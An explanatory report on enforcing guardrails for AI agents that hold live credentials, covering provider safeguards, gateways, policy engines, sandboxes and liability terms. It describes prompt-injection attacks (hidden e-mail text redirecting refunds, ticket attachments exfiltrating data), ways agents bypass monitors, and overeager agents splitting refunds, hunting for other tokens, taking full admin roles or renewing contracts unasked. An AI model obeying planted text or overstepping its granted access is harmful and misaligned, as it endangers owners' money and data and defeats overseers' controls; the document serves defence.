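# Enforcing guardrails on deployed AI agents that hold real credentials

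## Agents, credentials and the two questions to ask of any guardrail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs cause actions in other systems. Companies now use agents to answer customers, fix code, process invoices and maintain servers. To do this work, agents need live credentials such as passwords, tokens, certificates and API keys (strings that one program presents to another in place of a password). A guardrail is any measure that keeps an agent's actions within limits that someone has chosen. The model's maker supplies some guardrails and the organisation deploying the agent runs others. These guardrails act at different points between the model's output and the resulting action, such as a payment or deletion.

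"Agent" has no settled definition. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, loosely describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. This covers anything from a chat assistant with calendar access to layers of agents that hand work to one another.

### How text becomes an action

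A language model by itself only produces text. A customer-support agent at an online shop, for example, reads customer records and incoming e-mail and holds a token for issuing refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the software around the model, called the harness, puts the e-mail into the model's input along with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with stated arguments, in this case a $38 refund for order 4417.

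Money moves only after the harness attaches the token to the request and sends it to the payment system. The payment system checks the token, makes the refund and returns a confirmation. The harness adds that confirmation to the model's input, and the loop repeats, perhaps to draft a reply. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides such a loop into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It adds checks throughout the loop: filters on inputs, verification of the plan against constraints, permission gates and sandboxes around the action, anomaly detection afterwards, and logs at every stage.

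The tool call matters most for security. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) organize their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, around it because the caller's identity, the task's purpose, the permissions and the request's origin all have to agree at that moment. They assume that language models can't reliably judge what they are allowed to do. Under that assumption, a model's output is a request that another part of the system has to grant.

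### What a credential proves

A credential is a password, API key, token or certificate that makes another system accept a request. Its scope is the set of actions and data it gives access to. The support agent's token might allow only refunds, or it might give access to the shop's whole payment account, including payouts to new bank accounts, because that was the token someone already had. Several settings can together determine the scope. For agents in ChatGPT workspaces, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists the permissions in the source system, the scopes of the connected app, the connectors and actions an administrator has enabled, and how the agent authenticates.

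Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its present task needs. That access is easy to specify for the kettle complaint. For today only, the agent may open this customer's record and refund this order, up to its price. The principle is harder to apply to agents in general because nobody can list in advance everything they will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to handle this. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority only when a particular action calls for it. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this may be promising, especially for riskier deployments, but notes the overhead it adds to recurring jobs, such as handling a support inbox.

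Credential sharing means that several agents, or an agent and a person, use the same credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes how people commonly let agents use their logins, which leaves gaps in accountability. If the support agent works under the login of Maria from the support desk, the refund log shows Maria's name whether she or the agent issued the refund. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a link back to the user or system that operates it.

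Suppose the shop has done all of this, and the token is genuine, current and covers refunds. The payment system can then identify which client is calling. It couldn't do so with a plain API key, since anyone who obtains the key can present it. But the token doesn't show whether the shop wanted this refund, to this person, for this amount. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action. The scopes in ordinary tokens authorize only broad types of action. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, the scope email.send permits sending mail without restricting the recipient, the content or the task.

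OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes a case where every technical check could pass. An agent that processes invoices tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work isn't interrupted. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

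### How the support agent can go wrong

The simplest case is an honest mistake. For example, two customers are named J. Martin, and the agent refunds the wrong one. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a similar mistake by its coding agent in the engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The example is adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

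Another risk is prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. It works because the model receives the shop's rules and a stranger's e-mail in the same stream, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. An e-mail to the shop might say, in white letters on a white background, that all refunds now go to a new card. An inbox is therefore both a resource that the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which outsiders can steer it, as Surapani and colleagues observe. *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (Aleyner and Familusi, 2026), written for the software company Docker, describes a similar attack in which an attachment to a support ticket hides an instruction to query the customer database and send the results to an outside address.

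Practitioners call the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The support agent's job requires access to private records and exposure to untrusted mail. If the shop also lets it send replies without review, an attacker has a way to steal records through it, and the refund token adds a way to steal money.

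An agent overreaches when it understands the task but tries to help by taking a step that goes beyond what its owner approved, even with no attacker involved. For example, if the payment system rejects a $300 refund, the agent might issue two of $150. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one of its examples, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. This is a particular problem when the agent has live access, because a credential it finds may have a much broader scope than the one its owner chose for it.

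Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, though the company said it did not see this in practice at the time. The causes are hard to tell apart from the payment system's side, since each can produce a well-formed request with a valid token. Anthropic concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action. That is right for checks on actions, but a particular check may still miss some failures. A filter that searches for planted instructions does not stop the refund to the wrong J. Martin, and a cap on refund size lets it through too. The software developer Simon Willison, who divides the problem into accidental damage and prompt injection, worries more about injection, with good reason, because an attacker who fails can reword the e-mail and send it again.

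### Who supplies a guardrail, and where it acts

The phrase "the vendor's guardrails" conflates who supplies a protection with where it acts. The supplier may be the model provider, a cloud host, a specialist vendor or the deploying organisation. Microsoft, a cloud host, has an Azure SRE Agent that looks after running services. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review limited the agent's autonomy while standing credentials raised the risk, so Microsoft moved control from the model to the runtime around it. Red Hat, an outside enterprise software vendor, relies on masked credentials, layered sandboxes and a separate identity for each agent, according to Stevens (2026), in *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes*.

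A guardrail can act in several places. Training shapes what the model tends to propose, and filters screen the text that goes in or comes out. A guardrail can also act at the tool call, between the proposal and its execution, or at the target system, which can reject a request regardless of its source. A sandbox doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories because it surrounds the running agent and limits what the agent can reach.

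A buyer who knows who supplies a guardrail still needs to know where it acts. Anthropic's auto mode comes from the model provider, but its two checks run outside the agent's own model. A probe scans files and web pages before the agent reads them, and a separate classifier judges proposed actions before they run. Customers can add their own block rules to the classifier. The shop might write "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions. That rule comes from the deploying organisation, but it acts only as text in the model's input, and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence.

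| Control | Usual supplier | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank the owner's instructions above outside text | Model provider | In the model's training |
| Filter for planted instructions in e-mails and web pages | Model provider, cloud host or specialist vendor | On text, before the model reads it |
| Written rule in the agent's instructions | Deploying organisation | On text, in the model's input |
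| Classifier that judges proposed actions | Model provider, sometimes with customer rules | At the tool call |
| Gateway with a policy engine | Deploying organisation, often using a vendor's product | At the tool call |
| Refund cap in the payment system | Deploying organisation | At the target system |
| Sandbox | Any of the four | Around the running agent |

The gateway in the table is a service that all of an agent's tool calls or model requests must pass through. The policy engine is the program that takes a proposed action and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person".

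A provider safeguard is any protection from the company that makes or hosts the model, wherever that protection operates. Independent enforcement is a check on the agent's actions that the agent cannot skip. It runs outside the model, under rules the deploying organisation controls, though the software can come from a vendor. The refund cap is independent as long as the agent's token cannot raise it. It stops being independent if someone gives the agent an administrator's key.

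OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For refunds, that means the payment system, where a cap applies however the agent issues the refund. A check on the refund tool misses refunds made through a web browser or a command line. But the payment system receives an order number and an amount, not the e-mail that prompted the refund, so it can't check that e-mail for a planted instruction. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that no single layer can determine that an action is safe.

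### Observing, enforcing and isolating

Guardrails also differ in what they do about a bad action. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, sorts them into observing, enforcing and isolating.

Observing means recording what the agent does, so that people can detect problems and reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, which agent acted, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and the result. The shop may learn of a bad refund from such a record only after the money has gone, or not at all. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, summarises guidance that warns of compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

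Enforcing means stopping an action before it takes effect, or holding it until someone decides. Some controls that look like enforcement only advise. When Anthropic's probe flags a possible planted instruction, it adds a warning to the agent's input but still passes the text along, whereas the classifier can block. According to OpenAI's guide, advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Requiring a person's approval does enforce, but how well it works depends on how carefully that person reads the requests, and NIST warns that a stream of them trains people to click "allow" by reflex.

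Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox that limits what it can reach if other controls fail. A harness does not automatically provide this. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a prompt injection does limited harm inside a tight sandbox with narrow tool permissions, but the same injection could leak data or change systems where the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. A sandbox can block the support agent from the rest of the shop's network, but not from the payment system, which the agent needs to do its job, so the refund itself still needs a check.

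OpenAI's measure of the remaining risk is the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100 but doesn't limit their number, the maximum is $100 multiplied by however many the agent can issue before somebody intervenes. Intervening means both ending the agent's task and revoking its token, since ending the task may leave the token valid, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way.

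## What providers' own documents promise and what they leave to the customer

A shop that builds its support agent on a commercial model gets several safeguards from its suppliers. The model comes with safety training, the toolkit has places to attach checks, and a cloud host will rent out a gateway. The makers' documentation explains how each safeguard works, who can change it and where it stops applying. Because sellers write these documents, the documents are better evidence of a product's design and admitted gaps than of its performance. When a customer's e-mail leads to a refund, the safeguards apply in this order: the model's training and the text filters, then checks in the toolkit, requests for approval, the sandbox and the cloud host's access rules.

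### Training and text filters

Providers train their models to give some text priority over other text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* ranks messages from the developer, who writes the application, above messages from the user. Untrusted material should therefore stay out of developer messages, where its author would gain the developer's authority. The shop would put its refund policy in the developer message and the kettle complaint in a user message. The provider controls the training, which the shop can't inspect, edit or switch off, and a clever e-mail may still overcome it. OpenAI presents safety training as one of several layers against prompt injection. If the shop moves to another company's model, it gets that company's training instead.

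OpenAI's documents differ on how much a prompt can do. *Safety in building agents*, which recommends the older GPT-5 models, discusses an agent that offers a refund against policy. Its remedy is a stronger prompt with documented policies and examples. OpenAI's August 2026 guide relies on the payment system instead, which is safer because a stronger prompt makes wrong refunds rarer but doesn't prevent them. The older guide's advice on structured outputs is better. If the step that reads an e-mail can pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, it can't pass on a planted sentence about a new card.

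Filters judge the text separately. One such filter is the probe in Anthropic's auto mode, which runs on Anthropic's servers, according to *Choose a permission mode* in the Claude Code documentation. OpenAI offers developers built-in guardrails that redact personal information and detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The developer decides whether to include them. OpenAI calls these guardrails an effective first wave of protection but not foolproof.

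A filter can also fail to run, for instance because someone entered an invalid model name. When that happens, a 2025 version of OpenAI's guardrails library by default reports that nothing triggered and lets the request continue. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", though security engineers would call it failing open. It is a poor default for an agent that can issue refunds. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* instead recommends that an action not go ahead if its review times out.

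### Checks in the agent toolkit

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers add their own checks. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail is a function that the developer writes. One sample function rejects any tool call whose text contains "sk-", a sign of a secret key. Another uses a second model to judge whether the user wants help with maths homework. The first check is fixed and the second is probabilistic, and the customer can read, change or delete either. A fixed limit on refund amounts would also work the same way with any company's model, because it is ordinary code.

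Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last, so neither covers an agent in the middle, such as one that handles billing. Tool guardrails cover tools that the developer defined as functions, but not tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files.

Another gap is that input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have called a tool when one of them triggers. The shop's agent could send the refund before the check on the e-mail finishes. A developer can make the agent wait for the check, which slows it down. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect. The shop could wrap the refund tool in a function that compares the owner of the order with the sender of the complaint, which would catch the refund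 to the wrong J. Martin.

The toolkit also lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval. It then records each proposed call to that tool and pauses the run until the application approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints each request and then approves it automatically. That is fine for a demonstration, but a shop that copied the sample would cancel orders without anyone reviewing the requests.

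### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Anthropic and OpenAI have built more elaborate approval systems into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person must approve or reject most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second Claude model, called the classifier, does this instead. The customer's allow, ask and deny rules apply first and settle most of the actions they match. Most reads and edits inside the working folder also go ahead without review. The classifier reviews the remaining actions, and its default block list includes mass deletion in cloud storage, production deployments and printing a live credential into a file.

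Anthropic writes that list. Customers can print it, add to it and name the repositories and services they trust. An administrator can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode.

In Claude Code, an instruction can be interpreted by a classifier or enforced as a fixed rule, depending on where the customer writes it. If a user types "don't push" into the conversation, the classifier treats it as a reason to block. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the transcript every time, and the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For a "hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

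OpenAI's equivalent for Codex hands approval requests to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so anything the sandbox already permits goes ahead without review. The default policy is public, and companies can replace the part that concerns their own organisation. Their version takes precedence over an individual user's. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the current turn. OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

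Anthropic and OpenAI let their reviewing models read different things. Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input so that hostile text in a web page or file can't sway it directly, but this also removes evidence. If the support agent looked up both J. Martins, the classifier would not receive the records showing which one bought a kettle. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and can make read-only checks of its own. It could compare the two records, but an attacker's text could reach it through the same outputs.

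Neither Auto mode nor Auto-review covers every agent a customer might run. Auto mode supports only Claude models, including when they run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Applications built on OpenAI's API or Agents SDK do not automatically get Auto-review, and OpenAI tells developers to add review and enforcement themselves. A shop whose programmers use Auto-review in Codex could easily make the mistake of assuming that its support agent has the same protection.

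### Sandboxes

Codex starts with network access off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically confines the agent to its current workspace. The sandbox blocks access to files outside that boundary whatever commands the model issues, and it would do the same for another company's model running inside it. But a customer that stopped using Codex would have to set up its own sandbox.

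OpenAI supplies file and network boundaries, and the customer chooses how strict to make them. One setting, "danger-full-access", removes both. Claude Code has a comparable mode that skips permission checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment. The first time someone starts an interactive session in that mode, they see a prompt to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

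When a provider hosts the sandbox, it can enforce stricter settings than customers might choose. For example, Anthropic's web version of Claude Code ignores any instruction in a project's settings files to start without permission checks. But customers may be unable to see parts of a hosted environment, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain. Each new capability has to be configured, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. The support agent's link to the payment system would therefore break it.

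### A cloud host's fixed rules

A vendor's guardrail can work outside the model, as toolkit functions and operating-system sandboxes do. With a product from the cloud host Amazon Web Services (AWS), a security team can even set rules for an agent's tools without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The customer writes the rules, and AWS runs the gateway and policy engine that apply them.

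AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the design with an online retailer's support agent. The agent might refund too much, or look up one customer's data while serving another. Like Surapani and colleagues, AWS does not trust the model to judge its own permissions, so every tool call that goes through the gateway gets a separate decision:

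1. The gateway receives the call, for example a refund with an order number and an amount.
2. The policy engine compares the call with the customer's rules, written in a language called Cedar.
3. The gateway passes the call on only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

In AWS's sample, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. A rule can also use facts that the model cannot change, such as a customer's membership tier in a signed token. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it off the list it gives the agent.

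AWS is arguing for its own product, but its reasoning holds for calls that pass through the gateway. An agent with a shell and its own copy of the payment token could bypass the policy by calling the payment system directly.

Fixed rules can still be wrong. Customers can describe a rule in plain English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks the result with formal logic. It can find a rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, a rule that allows everything, or two rules that cancel each other out. It can't detect that someone typed $1,000 instead of $100, because either limit is logically sound.

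Ordinary Cedar rules also apply to one request at a time, so a limit of $200 per refund would allow a $300 refund split in half. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can use a session's history to require an earlier approval or keep a running total under a budget, over a window of up to 24 hours. But each history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the shop's software opened a new session for each e-mail, a customer who wrote twice would get two budgets.

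InfoQ (2026) reports a subtler problem from AWS's announcement. If three $2,000 transfers arrive at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers can let all three through, because none has settled yet. Whoever writes the rule has to count requests instead.

AWS also lets customers combine fixed checks with probabilistic judgments. Under its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can deny a call if a separate service scores the text's likelihood of containing an attack above a set threshold.

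AWS's policy engine counts as independent enforcement, even though a vendor sells it, as long as the gateway is the agent's only route to its tools. It checks tool calls regardless of how the customer built the agent, but only on AWS's gateways, whereas auto mode works on several clouds but only with Claude. The engine's rules are written in Cedar, which is open source, so the customer could move them elsewhere if it found or built another engine to run them.

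### Applying the safeguards to the support agent

The support agent can fail by making a mistake, following a planted instruction or overstepping its authority. How much each safeguard helps depends on the type of failure and, in most cases, on what the shop has added.

| Safeguard | Refund to the wrong J. Martin | E-mail that redirects refunds to a new card | $300 refund split into two of $150 |
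|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ranking of instructions | No direct effect | Makes success less likely | Helps only if the shop's instructions forbid splitting |
| Filter for planted instructions | No effect | May flag the e-mail | No effect |
| Function around the refund tool | Stops it if the function compares order and sender | Stops it if the function allows only the original card | Stops it if the function keeps a total for each order |
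| Approval by a person | Works if the request shows whose order it is | Works if the request shows the card | Works if the request shows the earlier refund |
| Approval by a second model | May catch it, given the customer records | May catch it | May catch it, given the earlier call |
| Sandbox | No effect | Can block other destinations, but not the refund | No effect |
| Cloud host's policy engine | Stops it if a signed token ties the session to one customer | Stops it if a rule fixes the card | Stops it within a session if a rule totals requests |

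Providers supply a dedicated safeguard that works without the shop's data for only one of the three failures, planted instructions. Stopping the other two requires information from the shop's records, such as who placed the order and how much the shop has already refunded. The provider can supply a place to run the check, but the shop has to connect it to those records.

### What the customer has to do

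The division of work depends on who runs the agent. If the shop runs it on its own servers, OpenAI's guide makes the shop responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the provider runs the model and processes the data the shop sends. If a provider hosts the agent, it takes on much of the work of securing the service and keeping customers' data apart. In both cases, the shop decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and when it needs approval. A platform that stores the shop's credentials has to protect them and enforce the access they give, but the shop remains responsible for limiting that access. If the shop connects its whole payment account, the platform won't narrow the connection. Surapani and colleagues likewise assign policies, credentials and operational responsibility to the organisation that deploys the agent.

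OpenAI advises against long-lived or shared keys. When a task begins, the system should create a token that records who asked for the work and what it covers, then exchange that token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource. The credentials should also stay out of the text that the model reads, because a planted instruction can't make an agent repeat a key that the model has never received.

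OpenAI wants approval requests to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource involved and the destination, because reviewers learn little from the name of a familiar service. A prompt that reads "Allow Payments?" is much easier to approve without thinking than one that names a $150 refund to a card the customer has never used. Connectors also need to be reviewed again after updates, since an update can give a read-only connector write access.

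Logs need to come from more than one source. Gateway records show what the agent attempted, and machine records show the machine's condition at the time. The harness can often add why the agent acted and which credential it used. When a provider operates the controls, OpenAI recommends finding out what evidence the provider can supply. OpenAI also recommends limiting how much content is stored, since a full transcript of the kettle complaint contains personal data that the shop then has to protect.

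A credential broker, a service that issues tokens on the agent's behalf, can stop issuing new tokens at once, but the old ones work until they expire or someone revokes them. OpenAI recommends running drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one in which the agent attempts to transfer sensitive data. That is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but a small company probably has nobody to run the drills, which is a reason to give its agent less access from the start.

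### Who bears the loss

The contracts put most of the loss on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (13 November 2026), customers are responsible for the actions its agentic features take on their behalf, including transactions, and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. Similar wording covers apps that people connect to ChatGPT, which they use at their own risk.

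OpenAI promises to cover some third-party claims, chiefly claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. A customer can lose that cover by disabling or ignoring the relevant safety features, which gives companies a reason to leave them on. The promise does not cover a shop's loss from refunding the wrong person.

A support agent that the shop builds itself falls under the business agreement. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the model's output, including human review where appropriate. If the shop's application leads a third party to sue OpenAI, the shop has to cover the cost. The terms cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the promises to cover third-party claims. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies'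 terms, reports the same cap in a more recent version, though a model wrote that summary.

ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes equivalent terms at Anthropic, which rule out recovery for indirect losses such as lost profits or data. The site counts such provisions on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so the AI companies are following ordinary practice for online services. But an agent with a payment token can lose more of a customer's money than an ordinary online service can. Suppose the shop pays its provider $500 a month and a planted instruction makes its agent send $40,000 to thieves. Even if the shop could show that the provider was at fault, the cap would limit its recovery to $6,000 unless an exception applied.

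Customers have less protection when they use beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that resell its models, so a company that runs Claude on Amazon's cloud has to seek recourse from Amazon if the platform itself fails.

Under the same terms, Anthropic may keep a customer's inputs and outputs and review them for safety for models that it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had earlier agreed to retain nothing. The customer can't switch this safeguard off, so a shop that sends its customers' records to such a model has to accept that Anthropic may keep and review them.

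### The case for bundled controls and for the customer's own

Anthropic makes the fullest case for safeguards that come with the product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) shares NIST's worry about reflexive approval and reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Many also write broad rules to avoid the prompts. A classifier doesn't tire over a long session, and in the company's own tests it did at least as well as people on every measure. It needs little setup, and Anthropic no longer charges for it on several plans. OpenAI makes the related point that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

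Providers can also learn from far more failures than any one customer. Anthropic's staff use auto mode, and the company describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Successive releases of Claude Code add new blocks, including two that few customers would think of. One stops the agent from requesting the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on, and the other covers links that carry private data in the address.

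Fast updates can also loosen a rule that a customer relies on. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a project's default branch, which usually holds the main copy of the code. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed them by default, subject to checks on what the push contains. A company that wanted to keep the block had to notice the change and write its own rule. If the company had already set its own deny rule, that rule would have stayed in force.

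That stability is one reason for the customer to have its own controls. Another is that the shop knows what the kettle cost, which card was charged and how long its returns policy runs. It can apply the same limits to models from different companies, and an auditor can read a rule about refunds more easily than predict a classifier's output. The shop also bears most of the loss, so it has the stronger reason to be strict.

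Anthropic and OpenAI both supplement the automated review built into their agents with other safeguards. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI runs Codex internally with Auto-review on, but its centrally managed settings require the sandbox. Its network policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

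## How enforcement outside the model works and what it can guarantee

An organisation that wants to set its own limits on an agent must put a check between the agent and the systems it acts on, and leave the agent no other route to them. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. It examines every request, and the program making the requests cannot alter or bypass it. The idea dates from 1972, and *Tether* (2026), a design for policing agents that work through a command line, applies it to language models.

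### One refund from request to log

Suppose the support agent works for the shop's European branch, and a customer writes that a €38 kettle arrived broken. Before the agent does anything, it needs an identity of its own. The platform that runs the agent can issue it a certificate showing which program is running. Surapani and colleagues keep this starting identity separate from any authority to act, so stealing it doesn't give access to the payment system.

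The shop also registers the agent, recording its owner, purpose and tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition. If someone has rewritten the agent's instructions or added a tool since registration, the fingerprint no longer matches and the task doesn't start.

The agent reads the e-mail, looks up order 4417 and proposes a €38 refund, but the proposal contains no key. In the design *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real secret only after authorizing the call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, keeps the keys in a small proxy program beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can then send requests through the proxy but can't steal the keys.

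The gateway also has to control where it sends the key. The vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) attaches a credential only to requests to the host registered for that credential. Without that restriction, a planted instruction could make the gateway send the payment key to an attacker's server.

The gateway passes the proposed refund to the policy engine, which looks up the order's price, its buyer and the original card. These facts must come from a source the agent can't write to. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give the example of an agent that must send Alice the public parts of a report, and only once. Her address has to come from a designated directory, not from an e-mail. The agent refers to stored values by labels, and the monitor retrieves the values itself, so the agent can't name the public summary and send the private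 report. The shop could take the refund card from the order record in the same way.

This refund is within the rules, so the engine returns "allow". If the customer had asked for a different card, it might return "ask a person". Surapani and colleagues want the approval request to show which documents influenced the proposal and to let reviewers narrow or edit an action as well as approve or deny it. In *Agenra*, each approval covers one exact call and works once. If the agent changed the refund from €38 to €83 after Maria approved it, her approval would no longer apply.

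The gateway now needs a credential to carry out the refund. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a service that creates one for each approved action. On Amazon's cloud, such a credential can permit one operation on one resource and last for 900 seconds. If the cloud's permission system can't express a limit precisely enough, the broker itself checks the request before forwarding it. A payment token may also permit refunds in general, so the gateway must ensure that this one is for €38 on order 4417.

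After the payment system makes the refund, the gateway logs it. Besides the details in OpenAI's minimum record, Kaptein and colleagues keep the facts the engine used and the version of the rules it applied, so an auditor can rerun the decision. Surapani and colleagues recommend linking each entry cryptographically to the one before, so that an attacker who took over the agent couldn't rewrite the log without being detected.

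The shop may want to stop a refund it has already approved, perhaps because the customer withdraws the complaint. The broker checks for revocation before it creates the credential, so the shop can cancel until then. After that, the credential stays usable for up to 15 minutes, though only for the approved operation. Surapani and colleagues would also revoke access when the task ends, when the agent's tools change or when someone finds planted text in the agent's memory. They found no settled way to cancel work the agent has already handed to other agents.

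### What makes the check unavoidable

None of this helps if the agent can reach the payment system another way. The policy engine can support a guarantee only when every action must pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues call this enforced compliance, and distinguish it from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine but could skip the call.

Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine is the paper's reference system. Agents call this engine before each step, through integrations with common agent frameworks. If the framework's code makes the call every time, the engine enforces policy on the steps the framework handles. But an agent that writes and runs its own script may act outside those steps. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat complete interception as an unproved assumption about the agent's environment.

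*aiAuthZ* lists three ways to close the bypass, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's configuration and raises an error if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools alongside the gateway.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.
3. Every secret stays on the gateway, so a tool that avoids the gateway has no credential to use.

The shop needs both the network restriction and the gateway-held secrets. If a script contacts the payment system directly, the payment system rejects it because the script has no token. But copying customer records to a public website needs no token, so only the network restriction stops it.

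*Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where data enters and leaves an isolated machine, because a monitor at the tool call covers only the actions the agent declares. But raw traffic is harder to interpret than a tool call. A call named "refund", with an order number and an amount, is easy to judge. *Tether* points out that existing monitors assume calls like this, whereas a terminal command may not reveal what it will affect. For example, a command that runs a script called "tidy-up" could delete anything.

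Surapani and colleagues use one attack to illustrate a similar trade-off. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to e-mail the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the e-mail service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it has to block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the software that coordinates the agent can connect the message to the invitation, but another agent could send mail by a route that bypasses this check. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

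The agent must also be unable to edit the rules or issue approvals, and each tool must have only the effects listed in its description. If the refund tool also changed the customer's stored card, the engine would have approved that change without checking it.

Finally, the engine has to block actions when it breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulators require a guarantee, though an outage then stops every agent. For the shop, a few hours of delayed refunds would usually cost less than a few hours of unchecked refunds.

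### The policy function

Kaptein and colleagues express each rule as a function that scores an action before it runs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, the steps the agent has completed so far in the task. The proposed action, with its arguments, is s*. Σ is the organisational state, which covers facts that no single agent's path contains, such as what other agents have done today. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the rule. It has to be deterministic, always giving the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

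Different rules need different inputs:

| Rule for refunds and e-mail | Agent | Path | Proposed action | Organisational state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the support agent may issue refunds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No refund above €200 | No | No | Yes | No |
| No refund to a new card without an earlier approval | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No outside e-mail after opening staff records | No | Yes | Yes | No |
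| No more than €1,000 in refunds a day across all agents | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary access control, like the rule about who may issue refunds, compares the agent and the type of action with a list, and returns 0 if the action is on the list and 1 if it isn't. Kaptein and colleagues call this a special case of the function, one that leaves out the path, the arguments and the organisational state. It can prevent an agent from sending e-mail by not giving it an e-mail tool. But an agent that may both read customer records and send e-mail can leak those records, because a list of permissions doesn't distinguish the leak from an ordinary reply. This description fits simple permission lists better than products such as AWS's gateway, whose rules can already use arguments and some session history.

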